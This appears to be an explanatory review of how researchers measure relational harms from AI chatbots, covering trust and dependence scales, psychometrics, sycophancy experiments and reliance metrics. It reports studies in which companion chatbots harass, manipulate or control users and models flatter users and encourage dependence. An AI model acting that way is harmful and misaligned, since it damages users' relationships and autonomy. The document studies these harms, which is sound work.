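# Measuring relational harms of AI systems: trust, dependence and changing expectations in user studies

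## What is a relational harm, and what does measuring one involve?

People talk to AI systems for company and comfort as well as for information. Some use companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which are designed for friendship, romance or emotional company. Others confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises recent US surveys in which one adult in ten reported turning to chatbots for advice or emotional support, and 4% reported using them for company. Researchers who study how such use affects people use the term "relational harm" for an adverse outcome that arises within or through a person's continuing interaction with an AI system, rather than from a single bad output such as a wrong drug dose.

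Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his friends ignored him at dinner. The chatbot replies that this sounds hurtful and that he has every right to stay at home next week. A considerate friend might write the same. But the man has a conversation like this most evenings for eight months, the chatbot takes his side each time, and he keeps cancelling plans until his friends stop inviting him. Someone who read each message separately would find nothing to object to. Nguyen and colleagues describe this pattern, in which one supportive reply may be appropriate but a long run of replies that encourage withdrawal from other people may strengthen a harmful kind of reliance.

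Under the definition that Nguyen and colleagues use, an outcome counts as a relational harm only if it is linked to the AI system. Loneliness after a move to a new city does not count just because the person mentions it to a chatbot, but it does if the chatbot's replies made it worse. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) instead defines harm by whether people are worse off overall than they would have been without the AI companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. A researcher can look for a link in a transcript, but a comparison with life without the chatbot needs a control group or a substitute for one, because someone who drifted away from friends while using a chatbot might have done so anyway.

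### What tests of single replies leave out

Most safety tests of language models send the model a prompt and score the reply. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes three criticisms of using such tests to find harms that build up through interaction.

They object first that the tests are static. Small effects can compound over many conversations, attachments take time to form, and some model behaviours appear only after several turns. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this objection. The team built a single-reply test from 969 opening messages, all real ChatGPT queries or close rewrites of them. They checked the replies of 26 models against design requirements that prohibit, among other things, flattery, claims to have emotions, and offering the chatbot as a replacement for human connection.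 The best model, Grok-4.7, had a violation rate of 13.8% on the checks that applied, against 67.3% for Grok-3 nineteen months earlier. Violation rates rose in 229 longer conversations, but the differences between models followed the same pattern as on the opening messages. Developers can therefore apparently use a single-reply test to identify which models behave worse. However, the longer conversations had only two to five turns, far short of eight months of use.

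The second complaint is that such tests treat all users as alike. Researchers or paid crowdworkers usually write the prompts, and a model gets one score for everybody. One score may not be enough if the danger depends on the user's vulnerability, as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) proposes. The paper suggests that a chatbot might reinforce the unusual beliefs of someone prone to psychosis, and intensify the dependence of someone with an insecure attachment style. In its tests with simulated users, some Grok models moved to a high-risk extreme when the user showed signs of mania, while the risk from other chatbots stayed substantially lower.

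The third criticism concerns construct validity, meaning whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A rater can establish that a reply contains manipulative language, but not that the language changed anyone's decision. Classification is enough for toxic or illegal content, but when the harm is an effect on a person, researchers have to measure that effect. Ibrahim and colleagues still see a role for static tests, because once an experiment with human participants has tied a model behaviour to an effect on users, developers can test for the behaviour alone.

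Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft make a similar distinction in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. They built detectors for eight behaviours in chatbot replies, including claiming emotions and asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake. They call these behaviours risk factors and add them up over whole conversations. They decline to label any single reply harmful, since one affectionate message may be benign and a chat log does not record what happens to the user later. It seems right to read single-reply scores in general this way, as measures of how the product behaves and not of its effect on the user.

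### How researchers have classified the harms

The best-known classification also starts from what the chatbot does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 Replika users, taken from screenshots and posts in the app's largest Reddit community between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers read a random 2,000 excerpts and developed a list of 13 harmful behaviours in six categories, and GPT-4o then coded the rest. Harassment and violence made up 34.3% of the harmful instances, followed by what the team called relational transgression (25.9%), misinformation (18.7%), verbal abuse and hate (9.4%), substance abuse and self-harm (7.4%) and privacy violations (4.1%).

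A relational transgression is a chatbot behaviour that breaks the explicit or implicit rules of a relationship. Zhang and colleagues divide these transgressions into disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. In an example of disregard, a user wrote that their daughter was being bullied, and Replika changed the subject by remarking that it was Monday. In an example of control, Replika told a user to leave work early to spend more time with it. The researchers also classify the chatbot's role in each exchange by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. A chatbot that insults a user unprompted is a "perpetrator", while one that encourages a user's own plan to self-harm is an "enabler".

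The study found harmful behaviour in 29% of the excerpts, but this is weak evidence of how often Replika misbehaved in ordinary use, because users chose which moments to post and people post what is striking. The human coders found harmful content in only 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, or 23%, which suggests that GPT-4o applied the labels more freely than they did. The study also did not follow what happened to users afterwards. It infers two kinds of possible relational harm from the behaviours: damage to a person's existing relationships, and damage to their capacity to form and keep relationships.

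Other classifications sort different things:

| Work | What it sorts | Main divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Chatbot behaviours | Six categories, 13 behaviours, four roles |
| Knox and colleagues | Traits of the product, such as having no natural end to the relationship | 18 traits, by whether they mainly harm the user, the user's relationships or society |
| Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety* | Harms to emotional life | By timescale (single-turn, multi-turn, long-term), by who bears the harm, and by what the system does |

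Knox and colleagues present their links from trait to harm as hypotheses for others to test. Nguyen and colleagues' proposed Taxonomy of Relational Risks separates users' behaviour from the outcomes they suffer. Because the schemes use different units, their counts can't be compared. Tools for auditing products are still in development. NTU's *Understanding the Hidden Social Harms of Human–AI Interaction* (2026) describes a project under Renwen Zhang, who led the Replika study, to build an assessment framework with a $100,000 grant from Google.

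The schemes also differ on attachment. Ifländer and colleagues count one-sided attachment to an AI system as a relational harm in itself, because the user brings real emotional needs and the system has nothing at stake. Nguyen and colleagues hold that attachment, intimacy and affection toward an AI can be meaningful without undermining a person's well-being or autonomy. A researcher who takes the first view can treat a high attachment score as a finding of harm, while one who takes the second needs separate evidence that the user was harmed. The second view is the safer basis for a study, since some users credit companion chatbots with making them less lonely, and counting their fondness as harm would assume what the study is meant to test. Heavy use also needs separate evidence of harm.

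### Trust, reliance and dependence

If the harm is in the person, studies need names for what changes there. Three terms often run together in ordinary speech.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation. Reliance is a behaviour, such as acting on what the system says or turning to it for help. Emotional dependence is a felt need for the system as a source of comfort or connection, with distress at losing it or difficulty stopping. The man in the example trusts the chatbot if he expects it to judge his friends fairly. He relies on it when he asks about the dinner and then cancels. He is emotionally dependent on it if an evening without it leaves him agitated.

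Each of these can occur without the others. Someone who cannot afford a therapist may use a chatbot every night while doubting most of what it says, which is reliance with little trust. Another person may think highly of a chatbot but rarely use it. Nguyen and colleagues call turning to an AI for emotional support "emotional reliance" and do not treat it as a problem in itself. They call it overreliance when it becomes compulsive, shuts out other people or reduces the user's autonomy. Dependence can go unnoticed until the product is withdrawn. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

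Expectation drift is a gradual change in what a person expects of AI systems or of other people. For example, Ifländer and colleagues argue that a person who gets used to an AI companion that never misunderstands or needs anything may find human relationships harder to sustain, and may lose a sense of what they normally involve.

### One questionnaire, worked through

Researchers cannot observe trust or dependence directly. They call such a property a construct and infer it from indicators, most often answers to a questionnaire. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure for health and social research.

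Imagine a "Chatbot Dependence Scale" with three statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

1. I look forward to talking with the chatbot.
2. Talking with the chatbot is a good part of my day.
3. I am fond of the chatbot.

Each statement is an item. The construct is emotional dependence. Its operationalisation, the step that turns the idea into data, is the choice of these three items, this answer format and a total score. Five people fill in the scale and also report how many evenings they spent with friends last week.

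| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total | Evenings with friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 2 |

Five people are enough for the arithmetic only. Boateng and colleagues recommend ten respondents per item, or 200 to 300 in all.

People who agree with one of these statements tend to agree with the others. Items 1 and 2 correlate at 0.7, and each correlates with item 3 at 0.6. Researchers explain this pattern by assuming a factor, an unobserved variable that affects the answers to several items. An item's loading is its correlation with the factor. If one factor fully explains the correlations between items, the correlation between any two items equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.84 for items 1 and 2 and 0.72 for item 3 fit these data. Boateng and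 colleagues advise keeping items that load at 0.40 or above, so they would keep all three.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives consistent results across items, raters or occasions. A researcher can check consistency over time by giving the scale twice. For consistency across items the usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which Lee Cronbach introduced in 1951:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − S/T)

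k is the number of items, S is the sum of the variances of the items, and T is the variance of people's total scores. If the items were unrelated, T would equal S and alpha would be zero. When answers rise and fall together, T grows and alpha approaches 1. In the example, each of the three items has a variance of 2.5, so S is 7.5, and the totals have a variance of 17. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 7.5/17), or 0.84.

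That is a good result by the usual conventions. Boateng and colleagues give 0.70 as the common threshold and prefer values between 0.80 and 0.95. But alpha also rises as a questionnaire gets longer. Adding three items that correlated equally well with the rest would raise it to 0.91 here, even if they only reworded the first three. Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, warn that values above 0.90 may indicate such redundancy. They add that alpha describes the scores of one sample, so researchers should recalculate it each time they use a scale. Alpha does not test measurement invariance, which is whether the same score means the same thing in two different groups.

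A worse problem, which alpha cannot detect, is that the invented scale reliably measures fondness for the chatbot rather than dependence on it. Its items are all about whether the person likes the chatbot, and none is about need, distress or difficulty stopping. Someone who enjoys a nightly chat, skips it on holiday without a thought and sees friends as often as ever would score 15 out of 15 for "dependence".

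This is a failure of construct validity. Researchers check for this by comparing a scale with other measures. Scores should correlate strongly with a different measure of the same construct (convergent validity) and weakly with measures of something else (discriminant validity). The scale here would probably correlate strongly with any questionnaire about liking a product, which would reveal the problem.

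Criterion validity is the degree to which a score tracks or predicts an independent outcome that matters, such as lost sleep or withdrawal from friends. In the table, the correlation between total score and evenings with friends is zero. Person A has the lowest score and person E the highest, but both spent two evenings with friends. The scale would therefore be useless for identifying withdrawal among these five people, even though its alpha is 0.84.

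Better items would ask about unease when the service is down, or about failed attempts to cut back. Their alpha might well be 0.84 too, because the formula uses only the variances of the answers, not the content of the questions. A correlation with evenings at home would be more informative, but it would not show which came first, because people who already see little of their friends have more reason than most to talk to a chatbot.

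## How do questionnaires measure trust in an AI system?

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 30 different scales for trust in technology. Researchers ask people about their trust directly because observing whether people follow a system's advice would measure reliance rather than trust.

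### The standard scale

The most widely used scale is a 12-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote in 2000 for automated systems in general. They looked for clusters among words that people associate with trust in machines and turned the clusters into statements, which respondents rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements express trust, such as that the system is dependable, and five express distrust, such as that it behaves in an underhand way. Jian and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 between ratings of trust and distrust, and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse-score the distrust items, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12 answers into a single trust score.

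To study AI, researchers usually replace "the system" in a trust questionnaire with "the AI" or a similar term. Scharowski and colleagues note that more than half of publications make such changes, and that few then check whether the questionnaire still works.

McGrath and colleagues tested whether their questionnaire gives different trust scores for good and bad systems. In their first study, 270 US adults read a short story about a self-driving car, an assistant that recommends phone plans, or a medical diagnosis app. The system had performed well in half of the stories and badly in the other half. People who read about a good system scored 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher than those who read about a bad one. Answers to the different questions were also highly consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.94). A second study, with another 270 people, varied the system's honesty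 instead. In one version, the phone assistant put plans from paying sponsors at the top of the list without saying so. The differences in trust were about as large as in the first study, or larger.

Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. Together with age, gender, education, general willingness to trust and the version of the story, they explained 70% to 88% of the variance in intentions. But participants rated their confidence in a system they had only read about, then immediately rated whether they would follow its recommendations. The two sets of questions are so similar that a strong correlation was likely. McGrath and colleagues point out that people do not always act on their intentions, and call for studies of actual behaviour.

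One item, "I am familiar with the system", consistently correlated weakly with the rest of the scale (0.33 to 0.39). This matters particularly for companion chatbots, because someone who talks to one every night will be familiar with it whether or not they trust it, and that familiarity raises their trust score.

### Are trust and distrust one attitude or two?

Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 US adults two short videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. In one video the system worked properly, and in the other it failed. The working chatbot answered simple factual questions correctly, while the failing one claimed, for example, that the sky was brown. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 out of 7 when it was right and 2.00 when it was wrong, so the scale easily detected the difference.

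The team then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed set of factors reproduces the correlations between items. They judged fit partly by the comparative fit index, which should be at least 0.95, and the root mean square error of approximation, which should be below 0.06. A model with a single factor running from distrust to trust missed both targets, with values of 0.887 and 0.157. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fit better, with values of 0.952 and 0.103, although the second was still well above its target. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the −0.95 that Jian and colleagues had reported. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, as had two earlier teams.

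If trust and distrust are two separate attitudes, a single average can hide large differences between people. Suppose a newcomer to chatbots has no strong opinion and answers 2 to every item. An experienced user who has seen the chatbot do some things well and others badly averages 5 on the trust items and 6.2 on the distrust items. After the distrust items are reverse-scored, both people get the same trust score, 3.67.

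Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report separate averages for trust and distrust, without reverse-scoring any items. They suggest that high trust combined with high distrust may even be the best state for a user. Their example is a person who lets a chatbot write poems but always double-checks its scientific references.

However, the second factor may come from the wording. All the distrust items are worded negatively and all the trust items positively. People sometimes misread negative statements or answer them differently, and this alone can split a questionnaire into two factors. Researchers have seen this with scales for usability and for the look of websites. Both Scharowski's and McGrath's teams acknowledge that they cannot rule out this explanation.

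Scharowski and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that distrust is more than the opposite of trust. Positive emotion while watching the video correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. Negative emotion correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, the two correlations in each pair should be about equal in size. But the same pattern would appear if some people tend to choose higher numbers on every question, since this would push all four correlations upwards. A better test would be to word some trust items negatively ("the system is unreliable") and some distrust items positively ("the system is open about its aims"), then check whether the items group into factors by meaning or by wording.

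McGrath and colleagues found two factors but still use a single score because the whole scale has a high alpha. That is a weak reason, because 12 items in two closely related groups would also have a high alpha. Until someone settles whether one score is enough, it seems better to report a separate score for each factor, since readers can combine the two averages later but cannot recover them from a single score.

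### The three-item version

Twelve questions are too many to ask someone repeatedly during a conversation or every day for a month. McGrath and colleagues therefore created the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS) from the three items that performed best: being confident in the system, finding it reliable, and being able to trust it.

Researchers tested the short trust scale on 182 people with stories about good and bad performance, and on 180 people with stories about honest and dishonest recommendations. Half of each group received the short scale and half the full one. The short scale separated good from bad performance by 2.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for the full scale. It separated honest from dishonest recommendations by 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.8 for the full scale.

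The S-TIAS had an alpha of 0.97, which is above the level at which Tavakol and Dennick suspect that items are redundant. Asking people whether they are confident in a system is close to asking whether they can trust it. None of the three items is about honesty, yet scores fell when the assistant hid its sponsors, so the scale seems to measure an overall impression. It is useful for detecting a change in trust over a month, but not for finding out why trust changed. It also leaves out distrust, so researchers cannot use it to identify users who trust a chatbot's poems but check its references.

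### Scales based on reasons for trust

Other scales start from a theory of why people trust. In the best-known theory, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed that people trust someone because of that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. The Human-Computer Trust Scale builds on their work, and *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) uses a revised version. The scale has nine items about technology in general, covering competence, benevolence, perceived risk and structural assurance, which means confidence that laws and technical safeguards protect the user. One benevolence item is about whether the system will act in the user's best interest.

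Scharowski and colleagues object that such scales often measure how trustworthy people think a system is, rather than trust itself. Someone may consider a chatbot competent and well-meaning and still not want to depend on it for anything important.

Researchers have also tested some of these scales less thoroughly than others. *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), the HRI Scale Database's expert review of Moritz Körber's 2019 questionnaire, found evidence of reliability and validity but no test of the factor structure. Körber added two items after finishing the analysis. In *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024), an 11-item scale for consumer automation had two dimensions before people used a product and three afterwards. Before use, people did not separate how well a system performs from how it works. If the structure changes with experience, scores from before and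 after use may not be comparable.

Newer scales are specific to AI. Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, developed 16 items for research on human-AI interaction, and Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, developed a scale only for health advice. The most detailed is the Trust in AI Scale, which covers ability, integrity, transparency, unbiasedness and vigilance, along with global trust. *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)* began with 57 items, cut them to 30 using data from 883 people, and tested the shorter version on another 1,204.

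Wischnewski, Beisemann and colleagues (2024) used a bifactor model for their new scale, in which each answer reflects both a general attitude of trust and one more specific judgement. They report that the general factor accounts for 75% to 80% of the variance in total scores, so the specific judgements add some information, but not much. The most useful of these may be vigilance, which is how carefully people watch the system. Older scales correlate with global trust on the new scale but much less with vigilance, so a study that used only an older scale could miss a change in vigilance.

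Users may not make such fine distinctions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) asked 418 people in the UK to evaluate an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. They had difficulty distinguishing between the three. These were quick ratings of individual predictions rather than answers to the full scale, but they suggest that people may give one general opinion in reply to several different questions.

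### Trust in a chatbot as a confidant

The man whose chatbot always takes his side against his friends would rate it as dependable and reliable on the 12-item scale, because it is available every evening and has never broken down. But people also expect a confidant to care about them, keep their secrets, and tell them when they are wrong. The items on integrity and deception come closest to covering these expectations, and no item on the scale is about warmth or care.

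Two teams have tried to fill the gap by adapting management researcher Daniel McAllister's 1995 distinction between cognitive and affective trust among colleagues. Cognitive trust rests on judgements of competence and reliability, and affective trust on emotional bonds and concern for each other.

Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, had 151 people read descriptions of AI or human agents and rate them on pairs of opposite adjectives. The descriptions covered medical diagnosis, a self-driving taxi, personal training and tutoring, but not friendship. The final scale has 18 pairs for cognitive trust and nine for affective trust. The two factors correlated at 0.78, so people who thought an agent was capable usually felt warmly about it too. To keep the factors separate, the researchers removed six pairs that did not clearly belong to either one,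 including insincere–sincere, malicious–benevolent and discouraging–supportive. This is normal practice and makes the scale cleaner, but sincerity and benevolence are central to whether someone is a good confidant. These items may have fitted both factors because a good confidant needs both judgement and goodwill.

De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, surveyed 1,000 US adults, of whom 521 had used a language model. Their Trust-In-LLMs Index has six items and two factors, which they call closeness and reliance. The index measures reliance as an attitude, not as a behaviour. The two-factor model fitted very well in a separate part of the sample, with a comparative fit index of 0.995. But the factors correlated at 0.77, and some of the team's tests supported a single factor. The team chose the two-factor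 model partly because theory predicted it.

One item from De Duro and colleagues shows how a scale can fit well statistically and still be hard to interpret. It reads, "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine." Someone who insists on making their own decisions should agree with this strongly. Yet people who agreed with it tended to score higher on the other reliance items, so the scale counts agreement as more reliance. De Duro and colleagues suspect that people responded only to the first half of the sentence. The researchers also deliberately described language models as tools rather than companions, so even the closeness items do not directly address trust in a confidant.

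Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman developed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust for research on robots. It separates performance trust (for example, that the system is capable and consistent) from moral trust (for example, that it is truthful, considerate and genuine). The moral qualities are much closer to what people want from a friend.

| Scale | Items | Factors claimed | A typical item is about | Written for |
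|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues' scale | 12 | One, from distrust to trust | Whether the system is dependable | Automated systems |
| Human-Computer Trust Scale (revised) | 9 | Competence, benevolence, perceived risk, structural assurance | Whether the system acts in the user's interest | Technology in general |
| Trust in AI Scale | 30 | Global trust and five specific factors | Whether the system is unbiased | AI systems |
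| Shang and colleagues' scale | 27 | Cognitive and affective trust | Which of two opposite adjectives fits the agent | AI agents |
| Trust-In-LLMs Index | 6 | Closeness and reliance | Trusting the results but keeping the last word | Language models as tools |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (version used with chatbots below) | 10 | Performance and moral trust | Whether the system has integrity | Robots |

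### Trust in a chatbot that flatters

A chatbot that gives bad advice can score highly even on a scale with moral items. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users excessively. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people who gave advice, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. It then tested the effects of such endorsement in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US.

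In study 2a, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Study 2b repeated this with 801 people, half of whom were told that the reply came from a human. In study 3, another 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to either support or disapprove of the user's actions.

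Participants then rated how much they had been in the right, how likely they were to use the chatbot again for similar questions, and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing something about themselves. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic reply in points on a seven-point scale, except for trust, which was rated from 0 to 7. All differences are statistically significant.

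| Outcome | Study 2a | Study 2b | Study 3 (live chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People trusted the sycophantic model more, both as capable and as moral, but it made them less willing to apologise. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one.

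A company that used trust scores to choose between these two chatbots would pick the one that made users less willing to repair their relationships. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, trust fell sharply when the chatbot was wrong because participants could easily recognize errors, such as the claim that the sky is brown. People who ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel have no comparable way to check the answer. Many participants who used the flattering model described it as objective, fair or honest.

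In study 2b, participants gave lower ratings for performance trust and moral trust when they believed that the reply came from an AI rather than a human, but the flattering reply changed their views of the dispute just as much. A safety test that measures only excessive trust could therefore miss people who have little trust in a chatbot but are still strongly influenced by it.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, which is an important limitation. In study 3, the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people's dislike of a harsh critic rather than from the appeal of flattery. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes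 a good baseline hard to design. Study 3 also had no independent verdict on who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. Although the title mentions dependence, after one session the team measured only whether people expected to use the model again, not distress at losing it or difficulty stopping.

One way to address the ambiguity of high scores is to set a limit above which trust counts as excessive. Beltrão and colleagues did this for the nine-item Human-Computer Trust Scale, using surveys of 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about payment by facial recognition. Respondents also chose a phrase to describe their trust, and the team set the boundaries using the average scores of people who chose each phrase. On a scale from 1 to 5, they propose that scores up to 2.30 indicate too little trust, 2.31 to 3.60 an adequate amount, and 3.61 or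 more "overtrust".

Under this rule, a person who moderately agrees with every favourable statement, and moderately disagrees that the system is risky, scores 4 and counts as trusting it too much. But the team assumed that complete trust is excessive without having data on how well either system worked. They present the ranges as a first guide that depends on context. A score of 4 might be reasonable for a payment system that almost never fails but dangerous for one that often does. To judge whether trust is excessive, researchers also have to measure the system's performance.

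## How do studies test whether trust matches what the system can do?

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. The most direct test compares people's trust ratings with the system's record, as Ventura and colleagues did in their study of skin-lesion assessments. Each participant rated 15 assessments on sliders from 0 to 100, and the team measured how far the ratings were from the AI system's performance on the same cases. They found no evidence that the match improved with experience, but participants never found out which assessments were correct, so they had little to learn from.

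Trust ratings are also hard to compare with success rates, because someone who sets the slider to 70 is not necessarily predicting that the system will be right 70% of the time. Performance can also be measured in several ways. Ventura and colleagues used six benchmarks and found that questionnaire scores came closest to recall (the share of melanomas the system detected), while ratings of single cases came closest to accuracy.

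Many researchers therefore study behaviour instead. They test for appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

### The judge-advisor task

The usual experiment comes from research on human advice, in which psychologists call the person who decides the "judge" and the person who offers an opinion the "advisor". Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used it with 16 hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half invented by crowdworkers. For each review, the task had three steps:

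1. The participant reads the review, decides whether it is fake, and rates their confidence.
2. The AI system gives its own answer. For half of the participants, it also highlights the words that influenced it.
3. The participant gives a final answer, which can be the same as the first or different, and rates their confidence again.

Participants' first answers, given before they see the AI system's advice, matter because people often agree with the system by coincidence. If a participant and the system both call a review fake, a researcher who has only the participant's final answer cannot tell whether the system persuaded them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice. Most measures of reliance therefore count only cases where the two differ.

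Asking for a first answer may also change how people behave. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to commit to their own judgement before seeing it. People who use a chatbot at home usually ask it before forming their own judgement, so the task may underestimate how much they rely on it.

### Measures of how much people follow advice

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of all final answers that match the AI system's advice. The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

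weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose someone guesses that a repair will cost £100, the AI system estimates £200, and the person settles on £150. The weight of advice is 50/100, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

These measures show how much influence the advice had, but not whether it deserved any. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two ratios that take correctness into account:

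relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = rejections of incorrect advice / cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

For example, suppose two users each disagree with an AI system on 50 yes-or-no questions. For each user, the system is right on 30 and the user is right on the other 20.

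| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (30 cases) | 20 | 12 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | 4 | 12 |
| Switch rate | 48% | 48% |
| Relative AI reliance | 67% | 40% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 40% |
| Correct final answers | 36 | 20 |

The two users have the same switch rate, but only user A can tell good advice from bad. User B switches more often when the system is wrong (60% of the time) than when it is right (40%). B got 20 answers right, and would have got 20 by ignoring the system, 25 on average by tossing a coin, and 30 by always following the system.

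Studies need both ratios, because someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a milder version of this trade-off. When the system explained its advice with examples, people had higher relative AI reliance than when it pointed to features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than when it gave no explanation. The examples seem to have made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right.

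### Telling good advice from bad

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates two reasons for a person's score. One is how well they distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. The other is how willing they are to switch at all. Switching to correct advice counts as a hit, and switching to incorrect advice counts as a false alarm. The hit rate is the same as relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate is one minus relative self-reliance. A common measure of discrimination is

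d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means that the person is equally likely to switch whether the advice is right or wrong. User A has a d′ of 1.27 and user B has one of −0.51.

This changes how the hotel experiment should be read. Among the 100 people who saw no explanations, Schemmer and colleagues found relative self-reliance of 72%, and concluded that participants could largely recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 30%, which means that these people switched to correct advice 30% of the time and to incorrect advice 28% of the time, a d′ of about 0.04. They could hardly tell correct advice from incorrect, and rejected most of the incorrect advice because they tended to reject advice of either kind. Among the 99 people who saw highlighted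 words, the switching rates were 39% and 31%, a better but still poor d′ of about 0.23, and the rise in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem on a larger scale. It analysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When people disagreed with the AI system, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43, roughly a third of user A's.

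Berger and colleagues concluded that people were poor at telling the AI system's right answers from its wrong ones and switched to its answer too rarely. They compared this with having a second person, who had not seen the system's answer, settle each disagreement between the first person and the system. The second person sided with the system in 71% of the cases where it was right, about twice as often as people who had to abandon their own first answer. The second person also sided with it more often when it was wrong, but the systems were right 77% of the time overall, so the procedure raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. It improves decisions without improving anyone's trust calibration, but it requires a second person, who is usually unavailable when someone confides in a chatbot late at night.

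Designers more often try to help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice by having the system explain its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, people overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the study found no evidence that explanations helped them distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. A combined score can rise slightly just because people follow the advice more often and the advice is usually right.

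### What a rational user would do

The measures so far score people's decisions with hindsight. Suppose a navigation app is right 95% of the time when it and a driver favor different routes, and the driver follows it onto a road that closed an hour ago. The usual definition counts this as overreliance, although following the app was the sensible choice.

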